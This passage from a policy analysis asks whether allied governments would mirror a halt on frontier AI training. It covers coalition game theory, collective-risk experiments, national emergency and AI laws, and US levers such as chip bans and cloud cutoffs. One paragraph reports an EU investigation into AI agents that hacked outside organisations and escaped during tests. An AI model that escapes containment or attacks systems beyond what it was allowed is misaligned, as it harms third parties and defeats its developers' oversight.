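The issuing state might try to end the waiting by announcing that nobody will stop unless all ten do. The threat is hard to believe because, if one ally refused, the other nine would each get 9 × 3 − 8 = 19 by halting without it and nothing by giving up. Barrett shows that repeated dealings do not solve the problem if governments can renegotiate. Suppose a state that breaks the agreement must stop alone for a period while the others work. In a group of ten, each of the others would get 3 during that period but 22 if they forgave the offender and all stopped again, so they would forgive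 it. In a group of three, they would get 3 by punishing and only 1 by forgiving, so the punishment is credible. Penalties for outsiders could change these payoffs, and many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of states have joined.

Barrett also finds that the fewest states cooperate when cooperation would help the most. If each state gave up 28 by stopping, instead of 8, all ten would join, but each would gain only 2 overall. If each gave up 4, the stable coalition would shrink to two, although a full halt would give each state 26. When stopping requires little sacrifice, a few states have reason to stop even if the rest don't, and the rest know this.

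Real treaties are often larger than this. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, notes that at most three countries take part in a common version of the model, whereas 37 committed to emission cuts under the Kyoto Protocol and nearly all joined the Paris Agreement. Broad treaties may require less of their members. Governments may also look further ahead than the model assumes. In the example, a state would leave a coalition of nine if it expected the other eight to carry on. But if it expected more departures until only six members remained, leaving would give it 6 × 3 = 18 and staying would give it 9 × 3 − 8 = 19, so it would stay. With farsighted members, coalitions of three, six and nine are all stable. An ally that thinks its refusal would lead others to refuse has a much stronger reason to join than one that thinks nobody would follow it.

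A state also has no reason to free-ride if it gains more than it loses by stopping, whatever others do. Barrett gives the example of the ozone layer, where each industrial country stood to gain so much from banning the harmful chemicals that it would have wanted to do so even if no other country joined. An ally could be in the same position with AI if it hosted a large part of the dangerous work or thought the danger was much higher than 2%.

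### If one continuing project is enough

Suppose instead that a single continuing project is enough to create the whole risk, so that safety from a halt is a weakest-link good. In the base case, the ally loses 10 by stopping, including the gain it gives up. If everyone else has stopped, its own stop removes all the remaining risk, so r is 1. The left side of the mirroring condition is then 0.02 × 1 × 1,000 = 20, which exceeds 10, and the ally joins. If anyone else is still working, r and the left side are both 0, and the ally refuses.

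This is an assurance game, in which each state wants to stop if, and only if, it expects the others to stop. A complete halt and universal continuation are both stable, because no state gains by switching alone. The ally much prefers a complete halt, where it loses 4, to universal continuation, where its expected loss is 20. (The other 6 is the gain it forgoes.) But that preference does not make it safe for the ally to stop on the assumption that the others will too.

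An ally in this game cannot free-ride, because continuing would destroy the safety it hoped to enjoy. Experiments support the prediction that people free-ride less under these conditions. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute one after another under each of the three rules. They found the least free-riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods.

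The ally holds back because it doubts that all the others will stop. If it assigns probability q to everyone else stopping, its own stop is worth 20 × q, and it joins only if q is at least 50%. That threshold is hard to meet when many states have to take part. If each of the others is 90% likely to stop, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them do so is 53% with six other states and 48% with seven. The ally would join if it depended on six others but refuse if it depended on seven, even though it thinks each of them is likely to stop.

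Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum end their argument against racing with a set of payoffs. A state gets 5 if neither state races, 3 if it races alone, 0 if only its rival races, and something between 0 and 3 if both race. Racing alone is worse than joint restraint because even the winner faces the dangers of a hasty race. An ally with these payoffs would mirror a halt once it was convinced that the issuing state had stopped.

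In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) show that a weaker competitor may race even when the leader pauses. They model two states that can either pause the development of superintelligence, AI far better than humans at almost everything, or race towards it. In the model, pausing is safe and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The outcome depends on how much harm each state thinks a catastrophe would do compared with the benefit of winning safely, and on how far ahead the leader is. If the states think the relative harm is low, both race, especially when they are nearly level. If they think it is high enough, both pause. Two other outcomes are possible between these extremes. One is an assurance game, which the paper calls "Trust". In the other, called "Subversion", the leader pauses and the state behind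 it races because it sees a chance to overtake.

A request to mirror a halt puts an ally in that position, since the leader has stopped and the ally is behind. In the Trust case, inspectors who confirmed the leader's halt would persuade the ally to join. In the Subversion case, their report would only confirm that the ally had a chance to win. Something else would have to change the ally's view, such as coming to see a catastrophe as worse or victory as less valuable.

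### Which rule fits frontier AI

Whether an ally can leave the sacrifice to others depends partly on what would cause the catastrophe. If five projects each have a separate 0.4% chance of a disastrous accident, the total risk is about 2%, and stopping any one of them removes about a fifth of it, whatever the other four do. An ally that hosts one of the five would avoid an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 4 by stopping it, too little to justify giving up 10, although all five hosts would gain if they stopped together. If the 2% is instead the chance that nobody can control systems above a certain level with known methods, all five projects share the same flaw, and stopping four of them would achieve almost nothing.

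Most warnings about loss of control are of this shared kind, so the weakest-link rule fits them better. Misuse can follow either rule. AI-assisted fraud probably grows with the number of capable models that criminals can reach, but someone trying to make a biological weapon needs access to only one.

Few projects could be dangerous at present, because frontier training takes so much compute, and most compute is in the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues use this concentration to justify a model with only two states. It also makes Barrett's small coalitions less discouraging than they are for the climate, where emissions come from almost everywhere. A coalition of the right three states could cover nearly all the dangerous work. But a coalition of the United States, Britain and France would leave out China, and under the weakest-link rule it might achieve very little.

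The number of states that matter also grows during a halt, because followers catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that can each develop at any speed from zero to a maximum. Safety research advances at a constant rate, slower than the firms' top speed. The danger depends on how far the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research, so the other firm adds no danger until it takes the lead. If the leader pauses when its capabilities are already too far ahead, its existing systems remain dangerous until safety research catches up.

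On this view, an ally nine months behind the leader can honestly say that its work does not yet add to the danger. Its r would be close to zero for a six-month halt. If the leader halted long enough for the ally to catch up, the ally's work would eventually determine the risk. The ally might therefore refuse a short halt and accept a long one, even though it would give up more in the long one. The model leaves out ways in which a follower can be dangerous earlier, such as weaker security or less careful testing.

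Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms can restrain themselves without any government if the danger is great enough. When the risk is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and a slower joint pace are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. At high levels, the slower pace is still stable but constant racing is not. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research is faster and firms are more patient, although even very fast safety research does not rule out a race. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The firms in the model care only about lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the harm to society. They think the results may apply to the United States and China too. A government asking allies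 to join a halt would probably face most of its difficulty at intermediate levels of risk, where the outcome depends on what an ally expects others to do.

How long a halt has to last is disputed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement. Amodei's essay puts much less weight on such an agreement. If Lifland is right, the additive rule may describe the first months of a halt fairly well, but the weakest-link rule would describe most of it.

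The two rules lead to refusals that sound alike in public. An ally may stay out because it thinks the issuing state's halt has already made it fairly safe, or because it thinks its own sacrifice is pointless while China keeps working. Only the first ally is free-riding. To join, it would need a payment, a penalty or a larger stake in the outcome, while the second would need good evidence that China was stopping too. Germany's digital ministry, which thought effective regulation needed both the United States and China, seemed closer to the second position.

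### Groups that had to reach a target together

Economists and biologists have tested how people behave when a group must pay enough to avoid a shared disaster. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group reached €120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, each player lost all their remaining money with a probability they knew in advance.

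| Probability of losing everything if the group failed | Groups that reached €120 | Expected earnings per player if nobody contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €36 |

An equal share of the target cost €20 and left each player with €20. Paying that share was clearly worthwhile when the risk of loss was 90%, made no difference to expected earnings at 50%, and was a bad bargain at 10%. The failures at 10% therefore reflect sound calculation more than selfishness. The results at 90% are more worrying, because half the groups failed even though every member would have gained from success. Most of the groups that failed came close to the target. Players could see what others had paid but could not discuss a plan, so some groups may have been willing to pay but failed to coordinate.

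In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players communicate and varied what the players knew about the danger. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost about €15. Before buying, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

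In half the groups, the students knew that 150 chips would avert the loss. In the other half, they knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. A spinning wheel on the screen chose the threshold after they had contributed. Within each half, some groups knew that the loss would be €15, and others knew only that it would be between €10 and €20.

| What the students knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average proposal | Average total pledged | Average total bought |
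|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 8 of 10 | 152 | 147 | 151 |
| Threshold only | 10 of 10 | 149 | 144 | 156 |
| Loss only | 0 of 10 | 166 | 158 | 77 |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 167 | 155 | 80 |

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm it. In 16 of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, the total was so low that the loss was certain. The other four groups had at best a one-in-five chance of avoiding the loss, and all four suffered it.

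The prices explain the difference. When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, an equal share of 15 cost €6. A student who expected the other nine to buy 135 could save that €6 by buying nothing, but would lose €15 because the group would miss the threshold. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowered the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. A chip that could cost €1 was therefore worth €0.20 to its buyer (€0.15 from the lower risk and the usual €0.05), though it was worth €2 to the group as a whole. Uncertainty about the threshold turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, even though the students, prices and average loss were the same.

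With a known threshold, 98% of the students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. With an uncertain threshold, students proposed and pledged more, but most broke their pledges. A summit at which allies promise to halt could therefore succeed in an assurance game, where each ally wants to keep its promise as long as the others do, but achieve little in a prisoner's dilemma, where breaking the promise pays. Even in an assurance game, one defector can spoil the result for everyone. Two of the ten-person groups with a known threshold failed, each because one member bought far fewer chips than pledged.

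### When nobody knows how much restraint is enough

Barrett (2012) had predicted this pattern in theory in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*. He argued that treaties can easily coordinate countries if they know where the danger begins and avoiding it is worth much more than it costs, but that coordination typically collapses when countries are uncertain where the danger begins.

For AI, that uncertainty is large. Researchers have no agreed scale for how capable a system can become before people lose control of it, or for how much work can safely continue during a halt. An ally can thus tell itself that one more medium-sized project will probably not matter, as a student could about one more chip. Evidence that a catastrophe would be worse than people thought would raise L, but it might encourage cooperation less than evidence that a particular kind of system is dangerous.

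Roussel and colleagues find that moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence has the opposite effect, making pausing rational in more cases because neither state can be confident of winning. So an ally that doubts Mistral could ever catch up may be easier to persuade than one that is unsure where the danger lies.

Better measurement helps only if it is very precise. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would succeed when uncertainty was below a certain level and fail when it was above it. They repeated their game with narrower ranges around 150 chips. Eight of ten groups succeeded when they knew the threshold exactly, four of ten succeeded with a range of 145 to 155, and none succeeded with ranges of 140 to 160, 135 to 165 or 100 to 200.

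Governments would probably learn about a threshold gradually, after some of them had already decided not to act. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) studied this situation in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Their 240 participants, from the University of Western Australia, played in groups of six over ten rounds. Some groups knew that they had to raise $120. The others knew only that the target was between $0 and $240, and halfway through, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. A group that missed its target lost 90% of its remaining money.

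| Information about the target | Groups that raised at least $120 |
|---|---|
| $120, known from the start | 9 of 10 |
| $0–240 throughout | 3 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $84–156 halfway through | 4 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $108–132 halfway through | 7 of 10 |

The vaguer warning made almost no difference. The precise one raised contributions in the second half of the game, and the number of successful groups rose from three to seven, but with ten groups of each kind that rise could be chance. Only two of those ten groups raised the $132, or $22 per player, that would have made them completely safe. An incident that showed governments roughly where the danger was might bring more allies into a halt, but some would still do slightly less than was needed to be safe.

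### From students to governments

All these players risked small sums. The people in the Australian experiment went home with about $20 on average, including $10 for turning up, and Barrett and Dannenberg gave each student a separate €20 so that nobody could lose their own money. A head of government deciding on a halt would have billions of euros and possibly many lives at stake, but also months to think and advisers to help with the calculations. Higher stakes might make a government more careful about the danger, or more reluctant to pay.

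The games also leave out much of what makes an ally's decision difficult. The players started with equal amounts, chose at the same time and saw exactly what everyone had paid. In a halt, the allies have very different industries, the issuing state moves first, and training runs can be hidden. The students also faced no political pressure, such as a company threatening to move abroad or an opposition party promising to restart the data centres.

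An ally that has gained from the first months of a halt may be slow to start contributing, even if the issuing state is losing patience. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier game with a similar inequality, in which the software made three of six players pay the maximum for the first three rounds while the other three paid nothing. When the players took over, those who had paid nothing still paid much less than the others, and groups tended to stay in that pattern. Allowing pledges greatly improved the groups' chances of success, because the richer players could offer to make up the difference.

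The experiments are more useful for comparing situations than for predicting rates of success. Student groups coordinated on a clear threshold 90% of the time, but that doesn't mean allies would do so at the same rate. Barrett and Dannenberg did, however, assign students to the different versions at random, so the collapse under an uncertain threshold almost certainly came from the uncertainty rather than from the kind of people who took part. Students' dislike of risk made no detectable difference. The effect also appeared in Germany and Australia, in games with one round and with ten.

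Climate diplomacy fits the same pattern, though it is only one case and its outcome has many other causes. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, governments agreed that warming should stay below 2°C, then pledged cuts that Barrett and Dannenberg describe as almost guaranteed to miss that target. Despite having scientists, lawyers and years of preparation, the governments behaved rather like the students who proposed 166 chips and bought 77.

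## Legal obstacles inside the allied state

A government that has decided to mirror a halt still needs the legal authority to order one. In most allied countries, ordinary law gives the government more control over a released model than over the training run that produces it. Emergency powers are broader, but they expire quickly and courts can overturn their use.

### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Article 93 of the Act lets it ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask for risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". Systemic risk means, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. A request to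 withdraw a model needs no such finding, but it must be "necessary and appropriate".

An evaluation takes time. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the AI Office, which enforces these rules, to consult a board of national representatives before it can demand access to the model and its source code. A warning from outside experts can start the process. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes a group of 60 such experts, which held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and recursive self-improvement. Developers also have procedural rights under an older product safety regulation, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex. They normally get at least ten working days to respond, though the Commission can act sooner in an urgent case.

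A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a laboratory with sales of €1 billion, the maximum fine would be €30 million. In the earlier French example, six months of catching up was worth €6 billion, mostly to Mistral and the people around it, so a determined laboratory might prefer to pay the fine.

The Commission's powers also don't cover most training. The Act, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that this exclusion ends when a company starts using the model internally. A developer puts a system into service by supplying it for its "own use in the Union", and a recital treats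 a model inside such a system as already on the market. The Act has a separate exception for systems built solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which separates small experiments under controlled conditions from work on a product. On this reading, the Commission could act against a model that writes code inside Mistral, but not against the training run that produced it.

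Lawyers are already arguing over the exclusion. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the exclusion protects the companies because the agents escaped during tests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the case believe the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A halt order would need a much faster procedure than this one. OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, the Commission sent formal questions in October, and it may open proceedings in December or January.

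The Commission has no authority over national security. The Treaty on European Union makes it the "sole responsibility of each Member State", and the AI Act exempts military systems. France could therefore order a halt on security grounds even though the Commission could not. Mistral's lawyers might cite the Act's opening recital, which says that member states may not restrict AI development unless the Act authorises the restriction. The government could answer that the Act doesn't cover training before release, but no court has yet ruled on this.

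### The United Kingdom

Britain has no law on frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps, including weak controls on internal training and no power to halt deployment. Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies* quotes the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, which similarly concluded that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis".

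British ministers may already have the power to order a halt. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make emergency regulations that prohibit specified activities or confiscate property. They must be satisfied that an emergency "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur", that the need is urgent, and that existing law is too slow or too weak. The regulations must be in proportion to the emergency. They lapse after 30 days, or after seven if either House of Parliament fails to approve them, although ministers can make new ones.

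An ally in the base case sees a 2% chance of catastrophe, and few people would say that a catastrophe with those odds is about to occur. But the Act's definition of an emergency includes an event or situation that "threatens serious damage to human welfare". Ministers could argue that uncontrolled training is itself an emergency that is already happening. The wording supports that argument fairly well, though the government did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so courts have had little chance to interpret them.

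The National Security and Investment Act 2021 is less useful. It lets ministers make an order that is "necessary and proportionate for the purpose of preventing, remedying or mitigating the risk" to national security, but only if the risk comes from somebody gaining control of a company or asset. Starting a training run is not a change of control, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014, years before the period the Act covers. Ministers could, however, use the Act to stop a halted American project from transferring its model weights to a British company.

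Newer proposals would still leave a gap. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers data centres (Shelby, 2026, *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*), and ministers could direct regulated organisations to take "specific and proportionate action" against a threat to national security, according to a UK Government policy paper. On 19 October ministers added a clause about AI. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it would let them inspect developers anywhere in the world, require tests and impose sanctions. But consultation and secondary legislation must follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, and the bill is unlikely to have much effect until around 2028, according to the compliance website compliancehub.wiki (2026).

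A more direct power has attracted little support. In May the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed letting ministers shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk", and 11 MPs backed the idea, according to TechRound. In September the government also declined to support Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Ministers were then considering powers to restrict access to dangerous systems, but these powers would not necessarily stop anyone from training such systems (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*).

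### France, Japan and South Korea

In France, the prime minister can act beyond ordinary law in exceptional circumstances. During deadly riots in New Caledonia, a French territory, the government blocked TikTok there from 15 to 29 May 2024. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, ruled in April 2025 that such a block is lawful only if events are particularly grave, no milder technical measure is immediately available, and the block ends once the government can put a milder measure in place. The court found the TikTok block unlawful because the government had set no end date and had not tried milder measures.

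A halt on AI training would have trouble meeting that last condition, since nobody knows how long researchers would need to make further training safe. France could instead requisition a data centre under its defence code, but it would have to compensate the owner. The code requires a "present or foreseeable" threat to matters such as the protection of the population.

Japan's 2025 AI law does not let the government compel a halt. It allows the government to investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance and advice, but has no penalties. A binding order would need a new act of the Diet, Japan's parliament.

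South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The science minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but this power doesn't cover a training run that follows the rules. A company that disobeys faces a fine of at most 30 million won, about $20,000. The constitution gives the president a stronger power to issue emergency orders in a grave crisis when "there is no time to await the convocation of the National Assembly". The order lapses unless the assembly then approves it. After President Yoon Suk Yeol's failed declaration of martial law in December 2024, a Korean president would probably hesitate to use emergency powers against companies.

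| Power | Who decides | Finding needed | Earliest effect | How long | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Article 93 | Commission | "Serious and substantiated concern" for risk reduction | Weeks or months | No fixed limit | EU courts |
| UK: Civil Contingencies Act | King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | An emergency that "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur" | Same day | 30 days, renewable | Both Houses and the courts |
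| UK: National Security and Investment Act | A minister | A security risk from a change of control | Same day, by interim order | While needed | Courts |
| France: exceptional circumstances | Prime minister | Particularly grave events and no milder measure | Same day | Until a milder measure is ready | Council of State |
| Japan: AI law of 2025 | Government | No compulsory stop available | Advice at any time | – | – |
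| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Science minister | A violation of the Act | After an investigation | Until corrected | Courts |
| South Korea: constitution | President | A grave crisis and no time for the assembly to meet | Same day | Lapses if the assembly refuses | National Assembly and Constitutional Court |

### Proportionality and compensation

A halted European company, such as Mistral, could also argue that the order violates its right to property or its freedom to do business. Courts usually accept that governments may restrict both for a good reason, but they ask whether the measure can achieve its aim, whether a milder one would work, and whether the burden is fair. The facts that determine r, the share of the risk an ally's own stop removes, would also matter in court. If most of the dangerous work continued abroad, Mistral could argue that stopping its own work achieved almost nothing.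 The government would have a better case if the issuing state had already stopped and other allies were joining.

Germany's nuclear shutdown shows how expensive a quick stop can be. In March 2011, within a week of the start of the Fukushima disaster, German authorities ordered the oldest reactors to shut down for three months. A court in Hesse ruled in 2013 that the order for the Biblis plant was unlawful, partly because officials had not given its owner, RWE, a proper hearing. By then, parliament had passed a law to close every reactor by 2022. The Constitutional Court largely upheld that law in 2016 but said owners deserved compensation for some lost investments and generating rights. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion.

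One of them, the Swedish state company Vattenfall, had also sued under the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets foreign energy investors take a government to arbitration. It had claimed about €4.7 billion and received about €1.4 billion of the settlement. Many other treaties give investors similar rights in other industries, so a foreign fund that had paid for a data centre could make a claim after a halt, though it might not win. In 2016, arbitrators rejected Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay over health warnings on cigarette packets, because the government had acted to protect public health.

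An ally's exposure to legal claims depends on who owns its AI industry. Britain has no investment treaty with the United States, so Alphabet would have to challenge a halt at its subsidiary DeepMind in the British courts. South Korea's trade agreement with the United States allows American investors to seek arbitration, but it has a broad exception for essential security.

Compensation paid to a foreign company is a loss to the country as a whole, while compensation paid to a domestic one is largely a transfer within it. If the base-case ally sees a 50% chance of having to pay foreign investors 4, its expected cost rises by 2 and its action threshold rises from 3.3% to 4% (12/300). A finance minister would probably count payments to domestic companies too, and so want even stronger evidence before stopping.

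### Secret evidence and political approval

An ally may have to defend its order in court with evidence that belongs to the issuing state. In a 2013 case about the frozen assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities may keep sensitive evidence from the person concerned but not from the judges, who will otherwise decide the case without it. In Britain, a judge can hear secret evidence without the company challenging the order present, while a security-cleared lawyer represents the company's interests. Under either system, the issuing state would have to let a foreign judge see its evidence, or the ally would need its own.

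Politicians can block an order before it reaches a judge. The British regulations need approval from both Houses of Parliament. In Germany, state governments carry out many federal decisions and issued the reactor orders in 2011, so a federal minister might need the cooperation of both the states and coalition partners. A government without a parliamentary majority might be able to start a halt but lack the votes to extend it.

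### When a blocking statute applies

A blocking statute forbids domestic firms to comply with certain foreign orders. If the state issuing the halt orders companies in an allied country to stop before the ally has acted, such a statute could bar them from complying. It does not prevent the ally from issuing its own halt.

The EU's blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, bars EU companies from complying with the foreign laws it lists unless the Commission gives them permission, which it can do if not complying would seriously damage the company or the EU. The list covers American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, so an American AI halt would not trigger the regulation automatically. The Commission can add laws to the list if the European Parliament and member states do not object. It adopted an expanded list on 6 June 2018, which took effect on 7 August.

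Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 gives the government more discretion. A minister can forbid people doing business in Britain to comply with foreign measures on international trade that apply outside the country imposing them and "are damaging or threaten to damage the trading interests of the United Kingdom". Britain used this power in the 1982 dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline.

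Suppose Washington orders Alphabet to stop frontier training everywhere, including at DeepMind in London, and a British minister uses the 1980 Act to forbid DeepMind to comply. Alphabet then risks an American penalty if the work continues, and DeepMind risks a British fine if it stops. A British halt order would remove the conflict, because DeepMind would be stopping under British law. If the British government needed several days to decide whether to issue one, it could avoid the conflict by not using the 1980 Act in the meantime.

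Even a determined minister would find it hard to keep a laboratory working this way. Alphabet could withdraw chips or funding and give a commercial reason. Telekom Deutschland ended Bank Melli Iran's telephone contracts after the United States restored sanctions, and in a 2021 case between them the Court of Justice said that a company need not normally explain why it ends a contract. But if the evidence suggests that the company was obeying a listed American law, it must prove that it had another reason. A court must also weigh the harm the company would suffer by continuing the contract, which in Telekom's case included possible losses in its large American business.

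### From request to stop in Britain

If Britain agreed to mirror an American halt on frontier training, the Civil Contingencies Act could be the quickest way to do it. In the timeline below, the seven-day and 30-day limits come from the Act, and the other intervals are based on the assumption that the government wants to move fast.

| Day | Step | Likely cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Washington sends the request and a summary of its evidence | Secrecy rules |
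| 1–2 | The AI Security Institute and intelligence agencies check the evidence; lawyers draft regulations | Missing logs from the developer |
| 3 | Senior ministers decide and consult the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland | Disagreement between departments |
| 4 | The King makes the regulations, and ministers lay them before Parliament and serve orders on DeepMind and data centres | Unclear definitions of frontier training |
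| 5 | DeepMind saves its progress and stops its known training runs | Disputes over safety research |
| 6–9 | A judge hears an application to suspend the order | Evidence the judge has not been allowed to see |
| 10 | Last day for both Houses to approve | A rebellion by government MPs |
| 18 | Data centres finish reporting their largest users | Operators that don't know what their tenants are training |
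| 25 | Inspectors confirm that the known projects have stopped | Too few qualified inspectors |
| 33 | The first regulations expire at the end of the day | No replacement ready |

A halt would take legal effect in Britain on day 4, but Britain could not verify it until day 25, eight days before the first regulations would expire. By day 25, copies of model weights could already be abroad. A longer halt would need repeated regulations or a new act of Parliament. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is not an emergency measure, took seven months to get from introduction in the Commons to the Lords.

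### Real barriers and convenient excuses

A government that doesn't want to mirror a halt order can blame its own law. That excuse can be checked against how fast the same state has acted when it badly wanted something. In April 2025, British ministers feared that British Steel's Chinese owner was about to close the company's blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. Parliament met on a Saturday and in one day passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act, which let ministers take control of the furnaces. The UK Government's *King's Speech May 2026 Background Notes on Bills* (2026) says the aim was to avoid a "sudden and disorderly halt of steel making". Ministers could probably get a similar power over data centres just as quickly, provided Parliament shared their alarm.

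Other allies can move quickly too. In 1993 the South Korean president used an emergency order to ban bank accounts under false names, and it took effect the same evening. In 2022 EU governments adopted an emergency levy on energy companies about three weeks after the Commission proposed it. But a government's ability to act quickly doesn't mean courts will uphold what it does, as the TikTok and Biblis rulings show. An ally that says it worries about losing in court may therefore be sincere, even if it has acted faster before.

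A government that lacks the legal power to order a halt can still ask companies to stop. In May 2011 Japan's prime minister, Naoto Kan, had no legal power to close the Hamaoka nuclear plant, which stood in an earthquake zone, so he asked its owner to do it. The company shut down the last working reactor eight days later. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind already supports a slower pace of AI development, so a British government without the right law could begin with a request. An ally that neither asks its companies to stop nor starts drafting the missing law is probably not being held back by its law.

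The European Commission has a stronger excuse than most national governments for not mirroring a halt order. It cannot give itself new powers over research, and an ordinary amendment to the AI Act needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. The last amendment, which mostly relaxed or postponed rules, took about eight months. The argument is weaker when a member state makes it, because the EU treaties leave each state responsible for its own security.

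Some objections that sound legal are really practical. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to insist that humans always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Six days later, on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said an AI law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). Parliament could pass such a law. Reynolds's real objection, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports it, was that most frontier development happens in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to foreign models if it regulated alone. Smith cites research that gives this concern some support, finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared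 with the United States, and 11% in the EU. But the objection would be much weaker if Washington had already halted and was asking Britain to do the same.

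## What pressure from an alliance leader can and cannot do

An alliance leader can penalize allies that refuse to mirror its halt order. These penalties raise S in the mirroring condition. The ally in the base case needs an S of 4 to mirror the order, so at €1 billion per unit, as in the French example, the penalties would have to be worth €4 billion.

The effect of a threat depends on how likely the ally thinks the leader is to carry it out. If the penalty for refusing is 8 and the ally thinks the leader is 50% likely to impose it, S is 4 and the ally mirrors the order. At 25%, S is 2 and the ally refuses. Some penalties can also slow laboratories directly by taking away something they need for training, even while the government still refuses.

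### The levers and their speed

| Lever | How soon it has an effect | A training run already under way |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing export licences for American chips | Months | Continues on the chips it has |
| Blocking foreign-made chips | Months | Continues on the chips it has |
| Cutting off American cloud services | Hours | Stops if it uses them |
| Cutting off American models | Hours | Continues, though research may slow |
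| Tariffs | Days as a threat, months as a cost | Continues until the government gives way |
| Withdrawing military protection | Days as a threat, months or years in practice | Continues until the government gives way |

A ban on chip exports takes effect slowly because chips already delivered keep working. Suppose a laboratory plans to increase its compute sixfold within a year, as Mistral does, with deliveries spread evenly. A ban would cut the compute it expected to use by 17% over the first month and by 56% over the first six months. A three-month run planned for the existing chips would finish on time. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, said in August 2025 that its products had no kill switch, so Washington could not simply turn off chips it had already allowed to be exported.

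The foreign direct product rules close one way around such a ban by extending American export law to some goods that companies abroad make with American technology. Washington expanded these rules for China in October 2022, according to Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023). Factories that make advanced chips depend on American machines, so a similar rule could stop a French company from ordering replacement chips from Taiwan, though it would not affect chips already in France.

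Either measure could still change the ally's decision, because an ally whose laboratory can work only at half speed needs an S of just 1. (The lost progress should then not count a second time as a penalty.)

The fastest way for the United States to apply pressure is to cut off cloud access. An American provider can close a laboratory's account within hours, which stops any training run on its servers the same day. If the laboratory has saved a copy elsewhere, it can resume once it finds enough chips, which might take weeks. Cutting off access can affect laboratories in many countries because American companies own so much of the world's compute, but it has less effect on a laboratory with its own data centres. An allied government could also order the provider's local subsidiary to keep the servers running.

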